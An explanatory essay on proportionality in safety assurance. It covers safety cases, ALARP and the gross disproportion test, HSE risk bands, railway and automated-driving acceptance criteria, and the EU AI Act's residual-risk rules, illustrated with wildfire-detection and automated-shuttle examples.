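# Proportionality in safety assurance: justifying that the remaining risk of an AI system is acceptable

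## Residual risk, safety cases and proportionate effort

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear operators, railways and oil companies have practised it for decades, and developers of AI systems now borrow its methods. No useful system is free of risk, so whoever approves one accepts some risk on behalf of other people and should explain to them why it is acceptable. Proportionality is the principle that greater risks call for more effort to reduce them and more rigorous evidence of the result. For example, software that sets patients' drug doses needs stronger precautions and evidence than software that reminds them of appointments, even if the two have much in common.

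### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a condition or event of a system that can lead to harm. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the example of a car's vision software that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading causes harm only if the car keeps its speed and somebody is in the way. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, divides that probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

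The sign reader is a machine-learning component, which means it learned its behaviour from data. Engineers supply many pictures labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the component until most of its answers match the labels, without a programmer writing rules for what a road sign looks like in fog.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with another learned component. A satellite photographs the region it passes over, and a neural network on board checks the images for wildfires. It sends the location of any fire to a ground station, which alerts the authorities. There are two hazards. The emergency services could miss a fire, or they could respond to a false alarm and be unavailable for a real fire. To control the first hazard, the alert service must find 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument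 captures.

Suppose the instrument captures 200 fires a year (the counts here are illustrative). A service that only just meets the target misses ten of them. If lookouts on the ground report eight of those in time, two fires a year still burn without a prompt response. Those two fires, with the injuries and damage that the delay allows, are the residual risk from missed fires, which is the risk that remains after all chosen safety measures are in place. Better training of the network or more lookouts might reduce this risk, but neither would bring it to zero.

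### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Safety cannot mean freedom from all risk if some risk always remains. Habli traces this way of thinking to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), whose central distinction is between measuring risk and judging whether it is acceptable. According to *Public safety*, AIP's September 1976 editorial on the book in *Physics Today*, scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk. It is for the public or its representatives to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and so whether the thing is safe.

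ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and call it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards. They advise against using "safety" as a label, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a promise of complete protection. They say the tolerable level of risk depends on society's current values and needs review when new technology makes further improvement affordable.

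One can object that this definition conflates safety with acceptability. A patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills one person in five because the disease is worse, but it would be odd to call the operation safe. Acceptability takes benefits into account, while the ordinary idea of safety seems to concern only the danger. The objection has some force as a point about English, but it changes little for someone who has to approve a system, because the decision depends on whether the risk is acceptable, whatever we call it. It does give a reason to be suspicious of the word "safe" on its own, and to ask to whom the risk is acceptable and given what other considerations, as Habli wants settled before anyone accepts a risk. The people who gain from a system often don't bear its risk, and some measures that reduce harm take away other people's privacy or freedom of choice.

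### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Because the claim is limited to that setting, a safety case for wildfire alerts over one region does not cover another region with different vegetation and weather, even if the satellite and the network are the same.

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes between claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a verifiable assertion, for instance that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two.

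For the wildfire service, one claim would be that it finds at least 95% of the active fires the instrument captures over this region. The evidence might be a test on images of 1,000 fires confirmed by people on the ground, of which the network found 962. This score supports the claim only if the test images resemble the ones the satellite will take next summer, so the argument must include reasons to believe they do. It must also connect the percentage to the hazard, with an account of what happens to the fires the network misses.

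The score also does not justify setting the target at 95% rather than 90% or 99%. That justification belongs in the sufficiency argument, the part of a safety case that sets out why the measures taken and the evidence gathered are enough. This argument is easy to leave underdeveloped. In the example from Habli and colleagues, the limit on false alerts is the average rate of an existing fire alert service, 52 a month or 624 a year. Roughly three in four alerts could be false and the system would still meet its requirement, given the 190 real fires it would find in the invented figures above. Matching current practice is some justification, because fire crews already work with that rate, but it does not show that the rate is harmless. The safety case still needs an argument that crews will keep responding.

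### Why British industries adopted safety cases

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues describe the change as part of a move from rules to goals, in which the regulator sets the goal and the plant's operator works out how to reach it and shows that it has. Prescriptive rules can lag behind a fast-changing industry, and the operator knows its plant better than any inspector can. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) adds the principle that those who create a risk must manage it.

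The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases late. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people. The inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases have made these industries safer, despite their wide use. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that critics have found no robust evidence of its effectiveness as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt it because it looks sensible. Supporters can offer mostly individual examples. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, describes a 1970s oil platform whose operator, while preparing its safety case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief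 pipework without emergency shutdown valves. A failure there would have had major consequences, and the operator spent about £6 million on modifications. The example makes it plausible that writing down a safety argument can expose a danger, but it does not show how often that happens or whether an ordinary inspection would have found the same gap.

### The two demands of proportionality

The first requirement of proportionality is that safety measures match the risk. British law generally requires employers to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, a phrase whose meaning the courts settled in the Edwards judgment of 1949. Wilkinson explains that "reasonable" takes cost into account, and that the greater the risk, the more an employer can be expected to spend on controlling it. Spending six million pounds on pipework that could have destroyed a platform was reasonable, but spending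 that much on a hazard whose worst outcome is a bruised hand would be absurd.

The evidence must also match the risk. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) addresses this separately by splitting the safety argument for software into a "risk argument", which explains how the developers have controlled the software's contribution to hazards, and a "confidence argument", which explains why anyone should believe the risk argument. The principles behind the risk argument are the same for all software that can contribute to a hazard. For example, developers must always show that the software meets its safety requirements. However, the amount of doubt that may remain varies. The framework grades each contribution by the severity of the outcome and by how far the software, as opposed to other equipment, determines that outcome.

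| Criticality of the software's contribution | Doubt that may remain about whether the software meets its safety requirements |
|---|---|
| Critical | None |
| High | Some, if it is unlikely to lead to a violation |
| Medium | Doubt that would lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances |
| Low | Doubt that could lead to a violation, though not one to expect in normal operation |

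The top row is hard to take literally, since Hawkins and Kelly list ways each kind of evidence can fall short: tests may not trigger every output, analysis depends on the accuracy of a model, and field experience may come from a different setting. They recommend combining several kinds, which reduces doubt but doesn't remove it. The lower rows are more useful in practice because applying them means considering what the remaining doubt could lead to. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) later stated the general rule in less absolute terms, saying that confidence should be commensurate with the software's contribution to system risk.

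Wilkinson reports that some well-managed installations submitted poor safety cases, while some poor installations submitted safety cases that made conditions look better than they were. The second failure is the dangerous one. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Its history included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that raised no concern. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the review of the loss, counted among the contributing factors an outsourced safety case that "produced a large amount of paper". The documentation had grown without a matching improvement in how the danger was managed.

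The risk determines how much evidence a system needs, but nobody knows the risk until there is evidence. The UK nuclear regulator addresses this problem in a draft for consultation, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Under the draft, the rigour of the demonstration should normally follow the risk, but it should follow the hazard where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. In practice, this means considering how bad the outcome could be before giving credit for its being unlikely. A developer therefore cannot justify a lighter examination with a low but poorly supported risk estimate.

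Proportionality can also justify doing less. In June 2026 the same regulator replaced two of its guides on safety cases with a single shorter one, after a government review had called for an end to duplication. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to run a plant safely, rather than documents written mainly to satisfy a regulator. Besides wasting money, excessive documentation takes engineers' time away from serious hazards to record trivial ones, and a reader may never find the weak step in an argument that runs to thousands of pages.

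### The three questions of sufficiency

A sufficiency argument has to show that the remaining risk is low enough, that the people responsible have done enough to reduce it, and that the evidence is strong enough to support both claims. The draft nuclear principles also treat these separately. ONR requires that no individual bear an unacceptable risk of harm, and separately that operators take all reasonably practicable steps to prevent accidents. Other principles cover the assessment itself and the caution needed where knowledge is uncertain.

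The wildfire service has to show separately that the remaining risk is acceptable and that it has done enough to reduce it. The region's authorities might accept two fires a year without a prompt response. But if a cheap change to the lookouts' schedule would halve that number, the service has not done enough, however low the risk already is. In a valley with a single road out, the service may have taken every affordable measure and still leave residents with a risk that nobody should ask them to bear.

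Both of those judgements depend on the estimate of two fires, which in turn depends on how well the network was tested. Suppose the 95% came from a test in which the network found 19 of 20 fires. A network that finds only 80% of fires would do at least that well about 7% of the time. It would miss 40 of the year's 200 fires, and if the lookouts still caught four in five of those, eight fires would go without a prompt response, four times as many as the authorities were told to expect when they accepted the risk.

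A machine-learning component complicates the estimate of how much risk remains, the judgement of whether further work would reduce that risk, and the inference from a test result to a claim about the system in use, each in a different way.

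## Choosing the standard for accepting risk

An acceptance criterion is a rule for judging whether residual risk is acceptable. According to *Risk acceptance*, guidance on autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, some regulatory regimes have very clear criteria, such as ALARP, while elsewhere a developer may need a more ad hoc justification. The criteria also compare different things, so one system can pass some and fail others.

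Suppose a town plans to replace its minibuses with automated shuttles. The pedestrian most exposed to them is a crossing warden who steps into the road outside a school dozens of times a day. The warden's chance of dying in an accident with a shuttle would be 2 in a million a year, compared with 3 in a million with the human-driven minibuses. An expensive extra sensor would reduce the shuttle's figure further. Proving such a low figure by testing is very hard, but assume for now that both numbers are right.

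### Limits on the risk to one person

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE did so in 1988 and published a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992. In it, HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it when they can, whereas they accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

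HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach from nuclear power to work hazards in general. It has three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must stop or become safer, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
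| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE derived these limits from risks that people already ran. It found that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, though fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic at the time. Michael Barnes, who led the later inquiry into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept its general limit for industry but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could achieve it.

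This method establishes which risks people have put up with, but that does not establish that they should have to. A miner may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk because there is no other work nearby. HSE calls the figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. Most real decisions therefore concern the middle band, where the numbers alone are not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

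The shuttle is in that band too. Its risk of 2 in a million is one fiftieth of the public limit and twice the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The town may run it only if the risk is ALARP, which depends on whether the cost of the extra sensor is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring. The town may not need to make that comparison, because HSE expects operators to follow relevant good practice whatever their risk estimates. If recognised guidance for such shuttles already included the sensor, the town would have to fit it or provide equivalent protection.

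The limits are easy to misuse. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), safety consultants writing about the chemical industry, point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that individual risk is a total over all the hazards a person faces, while companies often assess one accident scenario at a time. Suppose the warden's risk of 2 in a million comes equally from four scenarios: the shuttle overlooks a pedestrian, its brakes fail, it skids, or it misjudges a gap. Each scenario's risk of 0.5 in a million would look broadly acceptable on its own, so an engineer who compared them with the limit one by one would wrongly conclude that the shuttle's risk was below the middle band.

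Individual risk also leaves out some of what the public cares about. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters at major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A minibus-sized shuttle is unlikely to kill that many people, but the public can object to a small risk for other reasons. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, even though the historic death rate was low. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that society expects from organisations responsible for young people. A town that runs shuttles past a school should expect the public to demand a similar standard.

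Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), from the European railway standard EN 50126, is a stricter kind of limit. It is based on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about ten. A new technical system may add no more than one twentieth of that rate to anyone's yearly risk of death, because people are exposed to several technical systems at once. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, used recent German mortality figures to put the limit at about 2.5 in a million per year. This implies a yearly death rate of about 50 in a million among the children.

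The shuttle passes with a risk of 2 in a million, while the minibuses it would replace fail with 3. The margin is thin and depends partly on childhood mortality, which has nothing to do with shuttles. EN 50126 uses death rates from the 1980s, which were higher and give a more lenient limit. If childhood mortality fell by another quarter, the limit would drop below 1.9 in a million and the shuttle would fail. The result also depends on what counts as one system. Shuttles and delivery robots from one company could each stay under the limit but exceed it if a regulator counted them together. MEM also doesn't compare a system with its alternatives, so it would allow a shuttle at 2.4 in a million to replace a bus service at 1 in a million.

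### Comparison with the existing service

GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", fills that gap. It is also in EN 50126. *Railway applications*, a European report on allocating safety requirements, covers both GAMAB and MEM as ways to work out how often a hazard may occur. Under GAMAB, the residual risk of a new system must not exceed that of an equivalent system whose risk people currently accept. The shuttle passes because its risk is 2 in a million and the equivalent system's is 3 in a million.

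That result could change with the choice of reference system. If the next town already runs automated shuttles with a risk of 1 in a million, they are arguably a closer equivalent than minibuses, and the new shuttle fails the comparison. A new kind of system may have no equivalent.

The word "overall" causes another difficulty because it allows a system to do worse on one kind of harm if it does better on another. Junietz and colleagues, who applied GAMAB to motorway driving, treated a fatal accident as ten times as bad as one with severe injuries, and noted that no standard weighting exists. Suppose the warden's yearly risk of serious injury is 30 in a million with the minibuses and 45 in a million with the shuttle, which has fewer fast collisions but more slow ones. If a death counts as ten serious injuries, the minibuses score 60 (3 × 10 + 30) and the shuttle scores 65 (2 × 10 + 45), so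 the shuttle fails. If a death counts as twenty, the scores are 90 and 85, and the shuttle passes.

Positive risk balance is stricter because the new system must be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if it can be expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), a survey of automated driving, describes this criterion as gaining attention over older ones from other industries. The warden's figures are favourable, but they cover only one person and one kind of harm. If the shuttle brakes hard whenever it misclassifies a shadow as a child, standing passengers may fall and drivers behind may run into it. The town needs injury and death rates for everyone on the route before it can judge whether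 the shuttle reduces harm overall. Even if it does, some people may be worse off, which is a matter of fairness.

The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Junietz and colleagues cite accident records showing that each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate at its introduction than the aircraft already flying, but the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. They argue that a stricter approval process would have prevented this progress, and that delaying automated vehicles could likewise lead to more deaths. Suppose the shuttle's risk to the warden were 4 in a million a year for three years and then fell to 1 in a million a year with experience. Over five years the warden's total would be 14 in a million, against 15 with the minibuses. But a warden who retires after three years would have faced 12 in a million instead of 9 and gained nothing from the later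 improvement. The argument from aviation supports careful monitoring after introduction, but it does not show that a pedestrian who never chose the shuttle should bear the extra risk while it improves.

### Unreasonable risk and the careful, competent driver

Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 applies this definition to faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification was incomplete or the system is not capable enough. For example, it covers a learned component that fails to recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, since nothing in the component has broken.

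The phrase is not enough to decide whether to approve the shuttle, because it doesn't define what is unreasonable. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper that sets out the concepts of risk in automated driving, uses the acceptance criteria to define an unreasonable level of risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen examine an industry white paper that defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The white paper also requires the remaining risk to meet legal and social criteria and to be acceptable to the company developing the vehicle. Koopman and Widen object that these definitions seem to give developers an outsized say in what risk is acceptable.

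Regulators have defined unreasonable risk more specifically for automated driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules in several jurisdictions. UN Regulation 157 covers cars whose driver can hand over control but must be ready to take it back, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that drive themselves within a defined operating context. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

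This comparison differs from the one with the minibuses, whose 3 in a million is the record of actual drivers, including those who were tired or looking at a phone. Suppose investigators attribute 1.2 in a million to speeding and inattention. A careful and competent driver would then expose the warden to a risk of 1.8 in a million, and the shuttle, at 2, would fail the legal standard even though it is safer than the existing service. To apply the standard, the town would need a breakdown of the causes of past accidents on the same kind of streets and in the same kind of weather. The EU rule ties the comparison to the operating context in this way, but Nolte and colleagues found no such link in the UN regulation.

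German national rules do not set one clear standard for acceptable risk. One provision forbids an autonomous vehicle to endanger life and limb. Another allows no significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The shuttle, with a risk of 2 in a million, fails the first provision if it is read literally, as any vehicle would. It plausibly passes the other two. Nolte and colleagues conclude that these contradictions create legal uncertainty that developers may be able to resolve only in court.

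The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more consistent. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and the Secretary of State must issue safety principles for judging what that standard is. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. On the invented breakdown, the shuttle fails this test too.

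The Act still needs detailed rules before anyone can apply this test to a particular vehicle. Nolte and colleagues knew of none in February 2025. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The main difficulty in writing the rules will be making a phrase about human conduct measurable. Examiners can recognise careful driving, but accident statistics do not record which drivers were careful.

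### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

Another approach sets no number and requires developers to reduce risk "as far as possible". The European Commission used this phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for "high-risk" systems such as those that influence access to jobs or education. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the requirement was unworkable, because a developer can always add one more measure. The town could fit the sensor, then a second one, and then limit the shuttle to walking pace, although few people would then ride it. Read literally, the requirement would rule out the shuttle until the town had done all three.

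Fraser and Bello y Villarino base their case largely on medical device regulation, from which the Commission had borrowed the wording. The medical rules state that reducing risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk, so an electrosurgical device need not run at a power too low to be effective. The Commission's AI proposal left out that qualification.

There was a separate dispute about cost. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, and the revised European version left no "room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

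Developers still have to stop reducing risk at some point, and in practice they stop at the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this term vague and closer to current good practice in the industry than to the best available protection. In AI, good practice may mean whatever the largest companies do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, for competitive reasons. On their account, the strict wording still leaves value judgements about risk to companies and standards committees, which need not explain them to the public.

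Fraser and Bello y Villarino granted that strict wording has an effect even if nobody follows it to the letter. It signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness, and it gives less room to a company that would like to resolve every doubt in favour of saving money. Their evidence that firms evaded the rule is also clearer than their evidence that patients were harmed as a result of it. But a rule that encourages firms to hide their reasoning is a poor fit for a safety case, which is meant to show that reasoning. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred an openly stated test of reasonableness, with input from regulators and affected groups, and suggested ALARP as a compromise. HSE had made a related objection to any rule that demands state-of-the-art controls regardless of cost, because such a rule, applied consistently, would oblige furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as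 those that produce medicines.

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires risk management measures that bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level judged acceptable. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. They must also control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The European Parliament had proposed the words "technically feasible". It had also proposed that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably".

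The technical feasibility standard does not require anyone to fit a sensor that does not exist, but it does not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observed that the standard would be workable only in combination with the draft Act's other references to reasonableness, some of which remain. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or technical information, and it refers to an appropriate balance in carrying out the requirements. A provider could rely on these passages to refuse an extravagant measure, though the outcome is uncertain. The shuttle's sensor is available, so on a strict reading the shuttle would not comply without it. However, the Act leaves road vehicles mainly to their own legislation, so Article 9 would affect the shuttle only indirectly, through future vehicle rules.

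Providers have more time to comply than they expected. The first set of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 9, will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, says in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time.

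Negotiators agreed the delay in May 2026, before the harmonised standards were in place. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act: deal on simplification measures* gives the completion of these standards as a reason for the new deadlines. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives providers a recognised way to meet a legal requirement. The one on risk management, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for, could explain how to judge residual risk in practice. Even when finished, it may not settle the hardest question, which is how much risk to fundamental rights a society should accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that technical committees have the legitimacy to decide this.

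### A numerical ceiling combined with ALARP

The shuttle passes two of these tests and fails two, and the town needs more information to apply the other four:

| Criterion | Result for the shuttle | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| UK tolerability bands | More information needed | Whether the sensor is reasonably practicable |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Pass | 2 in a million is below 2.5 |
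| GAMAB | Pass on deaths | Injuries or a safer reference system could reverse it |
| Positive risk balance | More information needed | Harm to passengers and other road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk, undefined | More information needed | A separate criterion for "unreasonable" |
| Careful and competent driver | More information needed | Fail if such a driver would leave a risk of 1.8 in a million |
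| "As far as possible", read literally | Fail | The sensor would reduce the risk further |
| "As far as technically feasible" | Fail on a strict reading | Whether cost may count against the sensor |

A developer who chooses a criterion after seeing the test results can usually find one that the system passes. The safety case should therefore state and justify the criterion before the results arrive. Where the law prescribes a criterion, as it does for automated vehicles in the UK, the developer has to start from that one but may still need a second.

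Some safety engineers propose two criteria for systems with machine-learning components, a numerical ceiling and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), with a separate argument for each. A system can satisfy ALARP and still be too dangerous. For example, a sign reader might miss one stop sign in 200, with no reasonably practicable way to improve it. It would meet ALARP, but a car that relied on it would still drive through junctions where it should have stopped. The technology may not be ready for the task even when its developers have done everything reasonably practicable.

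A ceiling alone has the opposite weakness, since a developer who has met it has no reason to do more. A fixed number also becomes outdated as technology improves, whereas ALARP adapts because a measure that was too expensive last year may be reasonable this year. This matters particularly for machine learning, where methods change quickly and nobody has established which set of measures is enough. For example, engineers can measure what share of a neural network's units their tests activate, but there is no agreement on what share is enough for a given use.

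The UK bands already have this structure, with a limit at the top and ALARP below it. But the public limit of 1 in 10,000 is 100 in a million, so a shuttle 33 times as dangerous to the warden as the minibuses could in principle pass if no reasonable measure would make it safer. A limit that takes account of the existing service would rule out such a shuttle. The town might require a risk below the 3 in a million that the minibuses already achieve, or a lower figure if careful drivers would do better.

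Either ALARP or the ceiling can be the more demanding criterion. If the shuttle's risk were 5 in a million and only an enormous sum would bring it below 3, ALARP might allow the town to forgo the expense, but the shuttle would still exceed the ceiling and the town should keep its minibuses. If the shuttle would also persuade many people to leave their cars at home, however, refusing it might cause more deaths on other roads than it prevents at the crossing. The town would then need to justify the ceiling in light of those deaths, and could not treat it as a neutral fact about safety. At 2 in a million the shuttle meets the ceiling, and the town must still settle whether it may leave out the sensor because of its cost.

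## Testing whether further risk reduction costs too much

The town may leave the extra sensor off its shuttles only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a rock fall killed a miner.

### The rock fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. According to an encyclopaedia entry on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the wall was very hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it. The fall came from a "glassy slant", a slippery layer that bonds poorly with the material around it.

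The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who had not done so could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board lost this case even though the defect in the wall was hidden. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports.

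HSE treats two passages of the judgment as the key to the law. Lord Justice Asquith described the owner weighing the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

The wording of the Act put the burden of proof on the mine owner, and there is also a practical reason for this. The owner knows the mine and the cost of supports, while a dead miner's family knows neither. If the family had to prove that supports were worth their cost, an owner could improve its position by never investigating whether they were.

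### The gross disproportion test

HSE expresses the test as a ratio in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. An operator may refuse a measure only if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The cost includes installation, training, maintenance and any shutdown needed to fit the measure, minus the savings it brings. The benefit is the monetary value of the deaths, injuries and illness the measure would prevent. With a factor of 3, an operator must adopt a measure whose benefit is worth £10,000 unless it costs more than £30,000. An ordinary investment appraisal would reject the same measure if it cost more than £10,000. Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, emphasises this difference in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025).

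HSE's own example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion during its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies the value of each kind of harm by the number of people and by that chance:

| Harm | People | Value per person (2003) | Benefit of eliminating the risk |
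|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

With a factor of 10, it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The sum looks small compared with 20 deaths because the explosion is so unlikely. If the frequency were 1 in 1,000 a year, the same calculation would justify spending about £9.3 million.

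### The value of preventing a fatality

The money values in this example date from 2003. The largest, the value of preventing a fatality, mostly reflects what people say they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. ORR gives the 2024 figure for Britain's railways as £2,467,000. If 100,000 people would each pay £24.67 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2,467,000 to prevent, on average, one death.

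With this value, the first line of the table rises from £6,684 to £12,335. If the injury values rose in the same proportion, the total would be about £17,100 and a factor of 10 would justify spending £171,000. On the 2003 values, the plant could refuse a safety system priced at £130,000 today because it costs 14 times the benefit, but on the newer values it could not, because the system costs only 7.6 times the benefit. An operator who compares today's prices with HSE's old table is underestimating what the law requires. The railway figure needs checking before use, since RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, a bulletin from the rail industry's safety body, announced another revision in 2025–26.

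HSE's simple method also counts a death prevented in 25 years the same as one prevented tomorrow. A fuller analysis discounts later costs and benefits. HSE's guidance allows a rate of at most 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits and requires at least 3.5% for costs, so the value of future lives is discounted more slowly than future money. At 1.5%, the plant's original £9,283 benefit falls to about £7,700. These rates are also out of date. Coverdale (2026) explains in *greenbook*, the manual for a software package, that in October 2026 the Treasury cut its standard rate for the first 30 years to 3% and withdrew the separate health rate. At 3%, the plant's benefits would be worth about £6,500.

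### How large the factor should be

No court has fixed a disproportion factor, and HSE has no formula for one. The usual rules of thumb, from HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987, are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of major hazard sites, sets a minimum factor of 1 or possibly 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable, and a factor of 10 or more at the boundary with intolerable risk. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely.

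Rail companies apply this differently. ORR found that Transport for London and ScotRail use a factor of about 3, while most operators judge each case separately. Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 c1243W* (2002) contains a minister's answer that the industry used £3.46 million per death for accidents with several deaths or risks close to intolerable. That figure already included some of the weighting, so multiplying it by 10 would count the same concern twice.

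It is not obvious why the factor should rise with the risk, because the benefit already does. Halving a risk that is ten times as large prevents ten times as many deaths. If the factor also rises from 2 to 10, the operator must be willing to spend fifty times as much, and the limit per death prevented rises from £4.9 million to £24.7 million. A company with a fixed safety budget could therefore prevent fewer deaths by following the rule than by starting with the reductions that cost least per death prevented.

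HSE relies on Tucker's words, and adds that a higher factor compensates for imprecise estimates, since an error leads to more deaths where the risk is high. Another argument is that fairness gives people who already bear a large risk a stronger claim to protection than people who bear a small one. This seems a good reason for some increase, but neither argument justifies a factor of 10 rather than 5.

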